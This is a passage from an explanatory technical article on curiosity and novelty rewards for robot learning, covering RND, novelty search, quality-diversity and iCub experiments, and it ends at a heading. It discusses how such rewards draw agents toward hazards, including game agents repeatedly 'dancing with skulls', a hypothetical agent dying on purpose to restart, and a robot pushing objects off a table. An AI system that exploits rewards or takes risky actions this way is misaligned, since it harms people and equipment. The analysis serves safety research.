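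This speed allowed Pathak and colleagues to test the method on a real Sawyer arm, with a depth camera above the table. Three objects at a time sat in front of the arm, and people replaced them after every 100 interactions or when none remained there. For each action, the policy chose one of 224 by 224 positions, one of 16 angles, and whether to grasp or push. The robot trained on 20 objects and learned to interact with them in fewer than 1,000 examples.

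The researchers then tested each policy for 80 steps on 10 objects that it had not seen in training. The disagreement policy touched an object in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. The 1% figure is weak evidence about the effect of noise, because the researchers did not add a source of randomness to the table, and the prediction-error policy, which was optimised by a slower, trial-and-error method, seems to have collapsed.

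The comparison with random actions is more relevant to hazards. With a reward designed to ignore irreducible noise, the robot made about four times as much contact with objects it had never handled as it did when acting at random. The camera recorded only whether something in the scene had changed, so the measurement does not distinguish a light nudge from a blow or show whether anything broke. The result is still good evidence that filtering out noise leaves a strong attraction to contact.

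Disagreement can also miss errors that all the models share. If none of the five can detect how full a bottle is, they may converge on the same average prediction and the reward will vanish, although the robot still cannot predict which bottles will spill. Running several models also takes a lot of computation. Bucher and colleagues point out that one video-prediction model can occupy an entire graphics processor. In their simulated maze, a related method explored more than theirs when it used at least 16 models and significantly less when it used small ensembles.

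### Subtracting the estimated noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a single network with two outputs. One predicts the next observation and the other predicts how much the real observation will vary around that prediction. The reward, averaged over the components of the observation, is

r = (squared prediction error) − η · (predicted variance)

The constant η sets the weight of the predicted noise. Training divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so the network can reduce its penalty by predicting high variance for an event. A second penalty term grows with the predicted variance, which discourages the network from predicting high variance for everything.

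In the invented cup example, the total error after 100 tries is 0.54. If the network correctly estimates the noise at 0.5 and η is 1, the reward is 0.04. An estimate of 0.4 would leave a reward of 0.14, more than three times the correct value. An estimate of 0.6 would make the reward negative and teach the robot to avoid the cup. Setting η to 2, as the researchers did in two video games, would also make the reward negative. A negative reward could accidentally protect against spills, but it would not protect a person's hand from an arm whose motion the model predicts perfectly.

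In mazes of four and six rooms, researchers gave the agent an action that filled about half of its next observation with random values. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error then visited far fewer places, while an agent that used noise subtraction was almost unaffected. In the game Bank Heist, the noise-subtraction agent also avoided the trap and covered more of the maze, but had a lower score. A related method, *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), subtracts an estimate of the error that would remain after training.

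Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to separate noise from learnable error exactly. Its estimates also become less reliable as the agent moves into unfamiliar territory. The correction is therefore least trustworthy when a robot first encounters open liquids or loose cloth.

Hou and colleagues compared several rewards on a simulated car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many it visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers.

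| Reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |

Disagreement greatly reduced the problem but did not remove it. Noise subtraction performed poorly even without noise, perhaps because the network treated learnable error as randomness. The results are averages over five runs in a single environment, and Hou and colleagues were comparing the methods with their own, a learning-progress reward that lost only 12.4%. The contrast with the earlier maze results suggests that noise subtraction depends heavily on the environment and its settings. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noise as an open problem.

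### Hazards that a robot can learn from

When these fixes work, a robot stops returning to an event merely because its outcome is random. They would prevent the hundredth spill more reliably than the first. In the invented example, noise makes up 11% of the reward for tipping the cup after one try and 93% after 100 tries. Removing it therefore barely changes the robot's early choices, and would do little to prevent a first spill that lands on an electrical socket.

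Fixes for the noisy-TV problem may also expose a robot to more hazards. A robot watching static learns nothing, but it is unlikely to hurt anyone. Once the screen stops earning reward, the robot has a reason to explore the rest of the room, including the shelves, cables and people. In simulation, agents with noise subtraction visited more places than agents caught by the television, and some of those places would be dangerous for a physical robot to visit.

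Fixes for the noisy-TV problem still reward model uncertainty, which more data can reduce, and many hazards involve this kind of uncertainty. Suppose a robot is rewarded when five models make different predictions about how hard its gripper can squeeze a thin glass before the glass cracks. Squeezing glasses until some of them crack is an efficient way to collect the data that would resolve the disagreement. The reward fades once the predictions converge, but it can rise again when the robot encounters a glass of a different thickness.

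## Novelty rewards: why rarely visited states are often dangerous ones

A novelty reward does not require a forward model. In the simplest version, the robot counts its visits to each state and receives a larger reward in states with low counts. Robots tend to visit dangerous states less often than safe ones, partly because of the danger.

### Counting visits

In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues give a common form of the reward:

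r = 1/√n

Suppose a robot receives a novelty reward of 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has visited a state. An arm that has held the same resting pose 10,000 times earns 0.01 for holding it again. If a mug has slipped to its fingertips only four times, that near-drop earns 0.5, fifty times as much. After 2,500 near-drops, the reward would be only 0.02. The attraction therefore fades with repetition, but each near-drop risks breaking the mug.

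Exact counts are useless for camera images, because two images almost never match pixel for pixel. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) uses a pseudo-count instead, which treats similar images as repeat visits. A program learns a density, a number for how typical an image is of everything the agent has seen, and works out how much one more view would raise it. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) sets out the calculation. With ρ for the density before the extra view and ρ′ for the density after it,

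n ≈ 1 / (ρ′/ρ − 1)

If one more view raises the density from 0.020 to 0.025, the pseudo-count is 4. If the density rises only to 0.020002, the pseudo-count is 10,000. The 2016 paper added 0.01 to the pseudo-count and multiplied the reward by 0.05, so the reward for a completely new image was 0.5 instead of infinite.

On a robot, the novelty reward depends on which images the density model scores as similar. A mug hanging by its rim may look much like a mug held securely. The near-drop would then get a high pseudo-count, like ordinary grasps, and so little reward. Pseudo-counts, like forward models, can therefore fail to register a hazard that barely changes the image.

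### Why dangerous states stay rare

Many dangerous states are hard to reach. Random movements seldom leave a plate teetering on the edge of a table, for example. Dangerous states also tend to end quickly. Suppose a walking robot records 20 observations a second and falls four times in an hour, for half a second each time. It records about 72,000 observations of being upright and 40 of falling. If its program treats each condition as a single state and sets the novelty reward to one over the square root of that state's count, the reward is about 0.16 for falling and 0.004 for being upright, a ratio of about 42 to 1.

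Precautions can widen the gap in visit counts between safe and dangerous states. A task reward trains the robot to stay away from the edge of a staircase, and a safety layer stops it when it gets too close. The robot therefore rarely visits the edge, and the novelty reward for approaching it stays high. In the extreme case, an accident destroys the robot, so it can't visit that state often enough to make it familiar.

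A robot that always seeks the state it has visited least will eventually visit all states about equally often. Suppose a robot can tell apart 100 arrangements of objects on a table, and in 20 of them something overhangs the edge. Random movement produces those 20 arrangements 1% of the time, but a robot that could always reach the least-visited arrangement would spend 20% of its time in them.

There is little evidence from real robots that unusual states are riskier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) describes a legged robot that learned three skills from task rewards while a separate safe policy protected it. The robot did not fall in 45 minutes of learning an energy-saving gait or in 29 minutes of learning to walk with its feet close together. It fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs, the least ordinary posture of the three.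 Balancing on two legs is also difficult, so we can't tell from these three skills whether the robot fell because the posture was unusual or because it was hard. The distinction may matter little for a novelty reward, since difficulty is one reason a state is rare.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation, or RND, replaces the count with an error that shrinks as observations become familiar. The program first creates a network with random weights, called the target, and never trains it. The target turns each observation x into a list of numbers, f(x), with no particular meaning. A second network, the predictor, receives the same observation and tries to produce the same list. The reward is the squared difference between the two lists:

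r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Here f̂(x) is the predictor's output. The program trains the predictor on the observations the robot collects, so its error falls for scenes like those the robot has already seen. A robot that has spent a week looking at an empty table receives almost no reward for looking at it again. When it first sees broken glass there, the reward rises because the predictor has not been trained on similar images.

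Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of images of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of training examples rose, just as a count-based reward would. In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target perfectly for every input, and then nothing would seem new. The digit test suggests that ordinary training does not produce such a copy.

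Burda and colleagues designed RND to avoid the noisy-TV problem. RND's predictor only has to match the target's fixed output for the current observation, rather than predict the next observation. After a robot has seen a coin land heads many times and tails many times, neither result produces much reward, even though the next toss is still unpredictable.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents with RND scored 8,152 points on average, while otherwise identical agents with a reward based on forward-model error scored 400. The game sometimes repeated an agent's previous action at random, so the forward-model agent could never predict whether its next step would carry it across the boundary between two rooms. It settled into moving back and forth between them.

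RND is still partly vulnerable to noise. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that RND and a newer method of estimating counts performed similarly on the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, but the count-based method did better when the game repeated actions at random more often. A screen of static can also keep producing images that RND's predictor has never seen, as happened to the agent that carried a television through a maze.

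### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed that their RND agent often kept interacting with dangerous objects in the game Montezuma's Revenge once it had collected all the task rewards it knew how to get reliably. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in another game, Pitfall!.

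They suggest that the behaviour might arise because dangerous states are hard to reach, and so appear less often in the agent's past experience than safe ones. This is the selection effect described above, but they report no count of visits to dangerous and safe places. Other explanations also fit. A moving skull and a jumping agent can form many different pictures, so the predictor may need longer to learn them all. The agent had also run out of easier things to do.

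The rewards recorded during one game make the rarity explanation more plausible. Burda and colleagues plotted the reward over the first episode in which the agent picked up a torch, and matched 16 of its spikes to kinds of event. Twelve came from lost lives or narrow escapes from enemies. The largest came from the torch, which was new to the agent. The smaller spikes came from fairly rare events that the agent had already experienced several times, so close calls still earned extra reward well after the first one.

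The agent jumped over the skull, and a near miss in a game does no damage. A physical robot that repeats near misses must move accurately every time to avoid a collision. If an arm has a 1% chance of hitting a glass each time it passes, it has a 63% chance of hitting it at least once in a hundred passes.

### What an accident costs the agent

An agent judges an action by the rewards it expects afterwards, so its willingness to take risks depends on how its program counts rewards after an accident. In games, programmers usually stop counting rewards at "game over". Burda and colleagues kept counting intrinsic rewards into the next game. In their example, Alice tries a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If her future were worth nothing after a game over, she might be too cautious to try. In reality, if she fails, she only has to replay the dull opening.

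An example with invented numbers can show how much this matters. Suppose each reward is worth 1% less for every step of delay and ordinary play earns 0.02 a step, so future rewards are worth 2 in total. The agent can attempt a jump that has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, it earns a bonus of 1 and carries on as before. The value of attempting the jump depends on what happens after a failure.

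| What follows a failure | Value of the future after failing | Value of attempting the jump |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of rewards ends | 0 | 1.5 |
| The agent replays 50 familiar steps for no reward | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| A person sets out new objects, which earn a bonus of 1 | 3 | 3 |

Playing safe has an expected total reward of 2, so the agent refuses the jump only if its sum of rewards ends at failure. In tests without task rewards, Burda and colleagues found that agents explored more rooms when the sum continued after death, and one run reached 21 of the 24 rooms. They did not extend this treatment to task rewards, because an agent could exploit it by collecting a reward near the start of the game, dying on purpose and starting again.

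The game agents in the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues avoided death only because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which was no longer novel. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, treat this as a reason why curiosity cannot ensure safety. The agents would stop avoiding death if restarting became interesting.

If a robot breaks beyond repair, the sum ends and the first row of the table applies. The learning program cannot learn this from experience, because a broken robot sends no more data. An engineer has to mark the breakage, or the states that lead to it, as an ending. If a person repairs the robot and the program continues as though nothing had happened, the second row applies. The reward does not include the cost of the repair or the technician's time.

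Laboratory routines can create the situation in the third row. When Pathak and colleagues trained a Sawyer arm on a table of objects, people brought new ones when none remained in front of it. Under that routine, a robot that had a novelty reward and planned far enough ahead would have a reason to push everything off the table. This is the loophole that Burda and colleagues avoided for task rewards, except that here the robot would gain new objects from a person.

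Automatic recovery also reduces the reward a robot loses in an accident. *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (2021) describes a controller that stands a fallen robot up again. The researchers trained the controller in simulation by dropping the robot from about half a metre at random angles and rewarding it for returning to a standing pose. The controller then worked on all their test terrains without further training. Automatic recovery saves people a great deal of work, but in the invented example, shortening the dull interval from 50 steps to 10 raises the value of the risky jump from 2.1 to 2.4. A robot with a novelty reward could therefore learn to risk more falls, and each fall would still wear its joints.

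### Searching for new behaviours

Count bonuses and RND reward individual moments, whereas novelty search compares whole behaviours. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe it as a form of evolution in which a program creates a population of controllers, tries each one, and makes altered copies of those that score best. The score measures only how much a controller's behaviour differs from earlier behaviour, even when the researchers have an objective in mind.

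The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises what the robot did, such as where it ended up. An archive stores the descriptors of controllers that were highly novel when they appeared. The novelty of a new behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

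Here μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbours. Suppose k is 2, the descriptor is the robot's final position along a line, and earlier controllers ended 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 metres in front of the start. A controller that walks forward to 1.0 metres has a novelty of 0.45. One that falls backwards and lands 0.5 metres behind the start has a novelty of 0.95, more than twice as much.

Lehman and Stanley expected novelty search to reward falls. In their account of a two-legged robot learning to walk, the first controllers make the robot fall, and the search rewards falling in a different way. They see these falls as useful steps because, once the search has used up the simple ways of falling, a controller has to keep the robot upright for longer to do anything new.

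In the physics simulation, each controller had 15 seconds to walk, and a fall ended the attempt. The descriptor used to measure novelty recorded the robot's position every second, and after a fall it repeated the position where the robot fell. Over 50 runs, the best controllers from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for controllers evolved for distance. The longest walks were 13.7 and 6.8 metres, respectively. Each run took hundreds of thousands of attempts, many of which must have been falls, and a physical robot would not survive that many.

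The choice of descriptor can also send a robot out of its workspace. Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search in a simulated maze, using the robot's final position as the descriptor. Novelty search solved the enclosed maze in 39 of 40 runs. When they removed two outer walls, it succeeded in only 5 of 100, probably because the robot could always reach a new final position by wandering off in a slightly different direction. Evolving controllers to get close to the goal did no better, with 2 successes in 100. A laboratory robot that wandered off in the same way might reach a stairwell or a corridor with people in it.

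Lehman and Stanley suggest restricting the search with a minimal criterion, a condition that a behaviour must meet before its novelty counts. They suggested this for efficiency, but a criterion such as "stay upright" or "stay on this side of the line" would also serve as a safety rule.

### Diverse behaviours on walking robots

Quality-diversity methods, the successors of novelty search, keep a collection of behaviours that differ from one another and also perform well. One of the best known, MAP-Elites, divides the range of possible descriptors into cells and stores the best controller found for each cell. A walking robot might end up with a good way of walking in every direction. Such a collection also helps after an accident, because a damaged robot can search among movements it already has instead of learning each one from scratch (*Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves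 Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, 2026).

Building the collection can take millions of trials, so researchers have mostly done it in simulation. In *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022) measured what could go wrong if a robot were not constantly reset. Their simulated six-legged robot learned to walk in all directions from a circular safe zone with a two-metre radius. They returned it to the start only when it strayed more than half a metre outside the zone.

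Their own method uses a group of forward models to predict where each new behaviour would take the robot. It discards behaviours that would probably lead towards danger and tries the most novel of the rest. If the robot leaves the zone anyway, it stops exploring and uses a known behaviour to return. The figures are averages over ten runs of 10,000 trials each.

| Method | Resets | Steps outside the safe zone |
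|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quality-diversity | 54 | 908 |
| With forward models, without safety selection | 114 | 1,040 |
| With forward models, safety selection and recovery | 0 | 1 |

The safest method also covered slightly more kinds of behaviour than the others, so seeking novelty inside a safe set did not reduce this coverage, at least in an empty circle. Lim and colleagues attribute the other methods' straying to choosing behaviours at random, so the table does not show an attraction to the danger zone. In a room with up to 15 columns, the researchers stopped favouring novelty and chose behaviours that seemed safe and predictable. They expected that novelty might have improved the collection slightly but would have made the robot less safe.

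In *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, Smith, Lim and colleagues (2023) tried the method without a simulator on a small four-legged robot. The robot explored within half a metre of a central point and had another quarter of a metre in which to recover. Each behaviour lasted five seconds. Versions without the recovery step managed about 100 behaviours on average, little more than eight minutes of walking, before the robot left both zones and the experiment stopped. With recovery, the robot completed a two-hour session and tried about 600 behaviours, or 1,400 when it did not spend time training forward models.

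Using predictions to select for safety helped the physical robot only slightly without recovery, whereas the simulated robot had seldom needed to recover. The two results are not directly comparable because the physical robot had much less room and far fewer trials to learn from. Smith and colleagues also restricted the joints so that the legs could not strike the body and the robot was less likely to turn upside down, which removed some novel movements before learning began. The experiment measured how often the robot strayed rather than how often it fell or broke, so the results do not show how much damage novelty caused or the limits prevented.

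*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) describes URSA, a method that taught a four-legged Unitree A1 robot a range of gaits from five hours of real-world data. The researchers point out that falling technically counts as a skill, because it is a recognisable way of behaving, and that it can damage the robot. URSA stores up to 4,096 descriptions of the robot's posture. When it adds a new one, it removes whichever description is closest to another, which keeps the collection spread out. A robot on its back looks very different from one on its feet, so a collection that valued only spread would tend to keep fallen postures.

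URSA prevents this by storing only postures that people have defined as safe, which here means upright. It also trains the policy to keep an estimated cost of unsafe states at or below zero. Because this is an expected cost over time, the limit discourages falls but cannot rule out an individual one. Grillotti and colleagues then disabled joints or whole legs and let the robot search its collection for a gait that still worked. Even with the safety rule, the collection was varied enough for URSA to beat the two comparison methods in three of five kinds of damage on the real robot and five of nine in simulation.

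### A door-opening robot trained with RND

Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity-Driven Learning of Joint Locomotion and Manipulation Tasks*, describe their work as the first successful use of RND in a real-world robotic task. Their robot has four wheeled legs and balances on two of them while using the others as arms. They trained it to open doors and to move a package from a table to a bin. For the door, the task reward was 1 at each step when the door was open within a certain range of angles, and 0 otherwise.

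Each policy learned entirely in simulation, in about an hour on one graphics processor. The robot first learned to stand. It then began to play with the door handle, which raised its novelty reward, and later opened the door slightly. Eventually it found the task reward and focused on it. In the package task, the robot pushed the package around the table, learned to grip it between its wheels and wiggled it.

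Without the novelty reward, none of ten training runs succeeded at any task. Ordinary RND, applied to everything the robot could observe, also failed every time. Schwarke and colleagues instead limited novelty to a few chosen quantities, such as the angles and speeds of the door and its handle and the robot's distance from the handle. At the lowest novelty weight they tested, six of ten runs learned to push a door open and eight learned to move the package. The choice of quantities also limits which hazards can attract the robot. It would earn no novelty reward for knocking over a vase beside the door, but it could earn extra for moving the handle unusually fast, because handle speed is one of the chosen quantities.

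The team added several measures against rough behaviour. A simulated episode ended if the robot fell or collided. It also ended if the package was away from the bin and touching neither the table nor the front wheels, because the robot might otherwise throw it. The team also penalised fast package movement and hard contact with the table. These penalties made the task harder to discover, so the team reduced them to a tenth of their full strength for the first half of training and then gradually increased them. This meant the penalties were weakest while the robot was exploring most.

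On hardware, the finished policy opened a push door more than 15 times in a row and delivered a package more than five times in a row. It lost its grip on the package once but quickly recovered it. Schwarke and colleagues describe the movements as highly dynamic and suggest using a different task reward to make them gentler. The physical robot received no novelty reward and did not learn from its actions. These trials are evidence that skills discovered through novelty can transfer safely to hardware, but the falls, collisions and thrown packages during learning could happen only in the simulator.

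## Learning-progress rewards and the iCub experiments

A learning-progress reward is based on how much a robot's model improves, so the incentive to repeat any one outcome should fade with practice. In an experiment with the humanoid robot iCub, such a reward still led the robot to return repeatedly to the boundaries enforced by its safety layer.

### Measuring improvement

One measure of learning progress is the fall in prediction error within a single activity. The invented cup example shows why noise drops out of this measure. The error after n tries was c/n, the learnable part, plus the noise s, so one more try brings progress of

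(c/n + s) − (c/(n + 1) + s) = c/(n(n + 1))

The two noise terms cancel. With c = 4 and s = 0.5, the reward for the next tip of the cup is 2 after one try, 0.036 after ten and 0.0004 after a hundred.

This calculation uses average errors, but a robot sees one outcome at a time. Suppose its model gives a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads, the coin lands heads, and training moves the estimate to 0.55. The model is now slightly worse at predicting the next toss, but its squared error on the toss it just saw has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.20, which looks like progress. A program that compares the error on each outcome just before and just after training on it will therefore keep rewarding noise, so practical versions average over many outcomes.

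The other common measure is information gain, or how much a new observation changes the probabilities in the robot's model. The first few tosses of an unfamiliar coin can change the estimated chance of heads a lot. The thousandth toss is just as unpredictable as the first, but it hardly changes the estimate, so the robot gets almost no reward for it.

### From Schmidhuber's proposal to a robot dog

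Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as the desire to improve a model of how the environment reacts. His system has a second module that learns how reliable the model's predictions are in each situation, and the reward is the change in that estimate. Schmidhuber also wanted the system to learn easy things before hard ones. In an artificial world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed, the model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search.

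In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) warned that a robot rewarded for large prediction errors could adopt behaviour that teaches it nothing and can be dangerous. They imagined such a robot finding that it can run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would take exact knowledge of the robot's body and the wall, so the robot could keep crashing.

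Rewarding progress avoids this problem only if the program compares the right errors. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) describes a robot in front of a television that shows static. The robot predicts badly with its eyes open and perfectly with them closed. If the program compares each error with the one a moment earlier, closing the eyes looks like a large improvement, and the robot gets stuck opening and closing them. By the same reasoning, a robot could alternate between knocking over a stack of blocks and sitting still.

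Their program therefore sorts the robot's experience into regions of similar situations and measures progress within each region:

progress = average error 15 tries ago − average error now

Each average typically covers about 25 tries. The robot estimates the progress it would make with each available action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate, but sometimes it chooses at random.

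In a first test, a simulated two-wheeled robot made sounds that controlled a toy. Sounds in one frequency range made the toy move at random, those in another made it stand still, and those in a third made it jump onto the robot. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. It first concentrated on making the toy jump onto it, because the distance was then always close to zero and easy to learn. It later switched to the sounds that kept the toy still, where the distance depended on its own wheels, and it rarely used the random range. Over 100 runs, it learned the effect of its wheels about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random. Its early preference shows that even an easily predicted collision can produce a progress reward until the robot has learned to predict it.

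Oudeyer and colleagues then placed a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and one it could bash. The robot could turn its head, swing a leg at a chosen strength and angle, or crouch and bite. Each action took about a second. Its sensors registered whether it saw a toy, had something in its mouth or had something swinging in front of it. People walking past could also set off the last sensor, which gave the robot readings it could not learn to predict.

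In a typical run, the robot began with random movements and then mostly looked around. Next it bit and bashed in all directions, usually without a toy in reach. Then it turned towards the toys, and finally it learned which toy to bite and which to bash. During this last phase, Oudeyer and colleagues found periods in which well-aimed bites and bashes were 30 times as frequent as with random actions.

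The sequence varied between runs. To study the variation, the researchers trained a simulator on several thousand actions from the real robot and ran the experiment in it 200 times. Every run included a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% included a period of repeated successful bashing. The researchers had not rewarded either action, but the robot turned to them because they were learnable and harder than looking around. Many ways to handle a breakable object also meet both conditions.

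Each toy on the play mat returned to its original position before the next action, so the robot could not lose one or push it into a bystander. The published measures count successful bites and bashes, so they are evidence of an attraction to contact but do not indicate how forceful it was.

### Two recent tests with noise

Learning Progress Monitoring, the method that Hou and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses two networks. One is a forward model, which the program updates at regular intervals. The other learns how large the forward model's error was before its latest update. The reward is

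r = (expected log error before the update) − (log error now)

Because of the logarithm, halving a small error earns the same reward as halving a large one, so big movements get no automatic advantage. The second network addresses the coin-toss problem by supplying an average over past outcomes instead of a single outcome. Under an assumption about the form of the noise, the researchers proved that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They also proved that a comparison based on a single earlier model can be negative even when the robot has gained information.

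In a test with handwritten digits, the learning-progress reward reached zero for both random and predictable transitions after about 150 steps. A reward that subtracts estimated noise took about 400 steps to do the same and favoured the random transitions until then. In a simulated three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, the learning-progress agent did better than every other method under both kinds of noise, averaging 1,434 places with a wall of flickering static and 1,340 with an action that replaced its view with a random picture. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states did best, with 1,276.

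The progress reward had a larger disadvantage in the simulation of a car in a valley. Without noise, the progress agent covered 76.5% of the possible positions and speeds, well behind the agent rewarded for disagreement between models. With noise, it covered 67.0%, slightly ahead of that agent. A progress reward seems most useful where noise is common, as it is around real contact, but none of these tests used a robot.

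*Curiosity-Critic* starts from a broader idea of progress. Each training step can improve the model's predictions for everything the agent has seen so far, or make some of them worse. An ideal reward would add up all these changes, but recalculating every past error at every step would take too long. Over a whole run, however, most of the terms cancel. Suppose the error for one place is 5 when the agent visits it, later falls to 3 and ends at 2. The improvements are 2 and 1, and their sum is simply the error at the visit minus the final error. The practical reward is therefore

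r = current error − estimated final error

A second network, the critic, learns the estimate during training. When an outcome is random, the final error is just the noise, so the reward falls towards zero.

The test used a 30 by 30 grid of cells. Each cell in one half had a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. After the agents had moved for 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well the model predicted the learnable half. The table gives averages over five runs.

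| How the agent chose its moves | Final error in the learnable half | Share of the last 5,000 steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Novelty, by counting visits | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation on position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Random network distillation on the pattern | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Progress measured on one outcome | 2.94 | 32.2% |
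| *Curiosity-Critic* | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| The same reward with the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The agent that measured progress on one outcome at a time did worse than random movement, as the coin example would suggest. Random movement was an unusually strong baseline here because the grid had no obstacles. The critic's estimate came within 5% of the true noise level in the random half after 400 steps, long before the model had learned the other half. Time spent in the learnable half does not fully explain the results, because the agent that counted visits spent more time there than the random agent and still ended with more than twice the error.

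For a physical robot, the two methods differ in when they give the reward. Learning Progress Monitoring rewards improvement that has already happened, while the reward in *Curiosity-Critic* is for what the model could still learn, so with an accurate critic it is largest at the first encounter.

### Curiosity on a humanoid robot

Frank, Leitner and colleagues (2014), in *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids*, rewarded a physical iCub for information gain so that it would learn a map of the poses it could reach and could later plan movements around obstacles. Cables drive the iCub's shoulder joints, and some combinations of joint angles require more cable than the robot has. The researchers write that a controller that does not deliberately avoid these combinations, and collisions with the robot's own body, "can and will break the iCub's cables".

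They therefore placed a safety layer between the learner and the motors. It is a low-level controller that deflects dangerous motions whatever the learner asks for. It keeps a geometric model of the robot and its surroundings, updates the model from the measured joint positions, and wraps the body parts and obstacles in virtual force fields. When two fields overlap, the layer computes a force that pushes the robot away. The motion follows the equation

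M·q̈ + C·q̇ + K·(q − q*) = sum of the protective forces

Here q is the list of joint positions, q̇ their velocities and q̈ their accelerations. M, C and K set the mass, damping and stiffness, and q* is the learner's target pose. With no protective forces, the arm behaves like a damped spring and settles at q*. Near a limit, it settles where the pull towards q* balances the push away from the limit, which may be some distance from q*.

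In the first experiment, the learner controlled three shoulder joints and the elbow of one arm. Each joint had three possible targets, at 25%, 50% and 75% of its range, which gives 81 poses. From each pose the learner could try to move to any of 16 neighbouring poses, so it had 1,296 actions to learn about. For each action, the learner counted how often the arm ended in each pose.

The reward was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

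D = sum over poses of P · ln(P/T)

T is the estimated probability of a pose before the latest observation, and P is the estimate after it. The program prepares each action with an imagined failure and an imagined success. The success changes the counts from 2 and 1 to 2 and 2, so the estimated probabilities change from ⅔ and ⅓ to ½ and ½. The formula gives

½ · ln(¾) + ½ · ln(3/2) = 0.0589

Every untried action therefore starts with a reward of 0.0589. If the arm then reaches the requested pose, the counts become 2 and 3 and the reward falls to 0.0201. An unexpected pose adds a new entry to the list and changes the probabilities more. Frank and colleagues give these values:

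| Real tries so far | Arm always reaches the requested pose | Arm always ends in the same other pose | Arm ends in a different pose each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0589 | 0.0589 | 0.0589 |
| 1 | 0.0201 | 0.0487 | 0.0487 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 0.0196 | 0.0345 |
| 3 | 0.0052 | 0.0103 | 0.0283 |

The last two values in the right-hand column contain a small error. The formula gives 0.0398 and 0.0333, and the printed values match only if P and T are swapped. The correct values make the contrast slightly stronger.

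All three rewards fade, but the relative gap between them widens. Suppose the counts for an action add up to 100. If 98 of them are for the requested pose, one more success earns about 0.000001. If the counts are spread evenly over five poses, one more observation earns about 0.0002, roughly 200 times as much. The robot chooses actions by comparing rewards, so actions with random outcomes can take up a large share of its tries even though they earn little in the long run.

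### Repeated runs into the limits

Frank and colleagues compared the curious learner with one that chose actions at random and one that always chose the action it had tried least in its current pose. Over 4,000 movements of the real arm, the curious learner spread its tries most evenly, except for the few actions that ran the arm into its cable and joint limits, which it repeated far more often than the rest.

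The table of rewards explains the direction of this preference, though perhaps not its size. The average action received about three tries, and an action that always ends in the same wrong pose needs only two more tries than a successful one for its reward to fall to the same level. So the larger peaks probably came from actions with varying results. The researchers found some actions where the same command sometimes brought the arm to the requested pose and sometimes to another, although the limits never moved. They attribute this to the mechanics of a light, cable-driven robot.

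For the second experiment, they placed the iCub at a work table and ran three learners at once, one for each arm and one for the torso. None of the learners could observe the others' poses. An arm could reach all its poses when the torso was upright, but the work table blocked some of them when the torso leaned forward. Because the arm's learner had no information about the lean, the same command appeared to have several possible results. Of the cases listed in the table, this one fades most slowly.

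The experiment ran for 18,000 movements, a little over two days. The robot alternated between exploring freely, working at its arm limits and returning to the table. By the end, it had chosen lowering an arm and leaning forward most often. The records for the two arms were very similar, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Much of this attraction came from missing information. The table never moved, so a learner that knew the torso's angle could have predicted when the table would get in the way, and its reward there would have faded faster. Frank and colleagues divided the problem among three learners because a single learner for the whole body would have had far too many poses to try on a real robot. Dividing the problem this way in other robots could also make a person or a piece of furniture seem more unpredictable than it is.

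### What counted as touching the table

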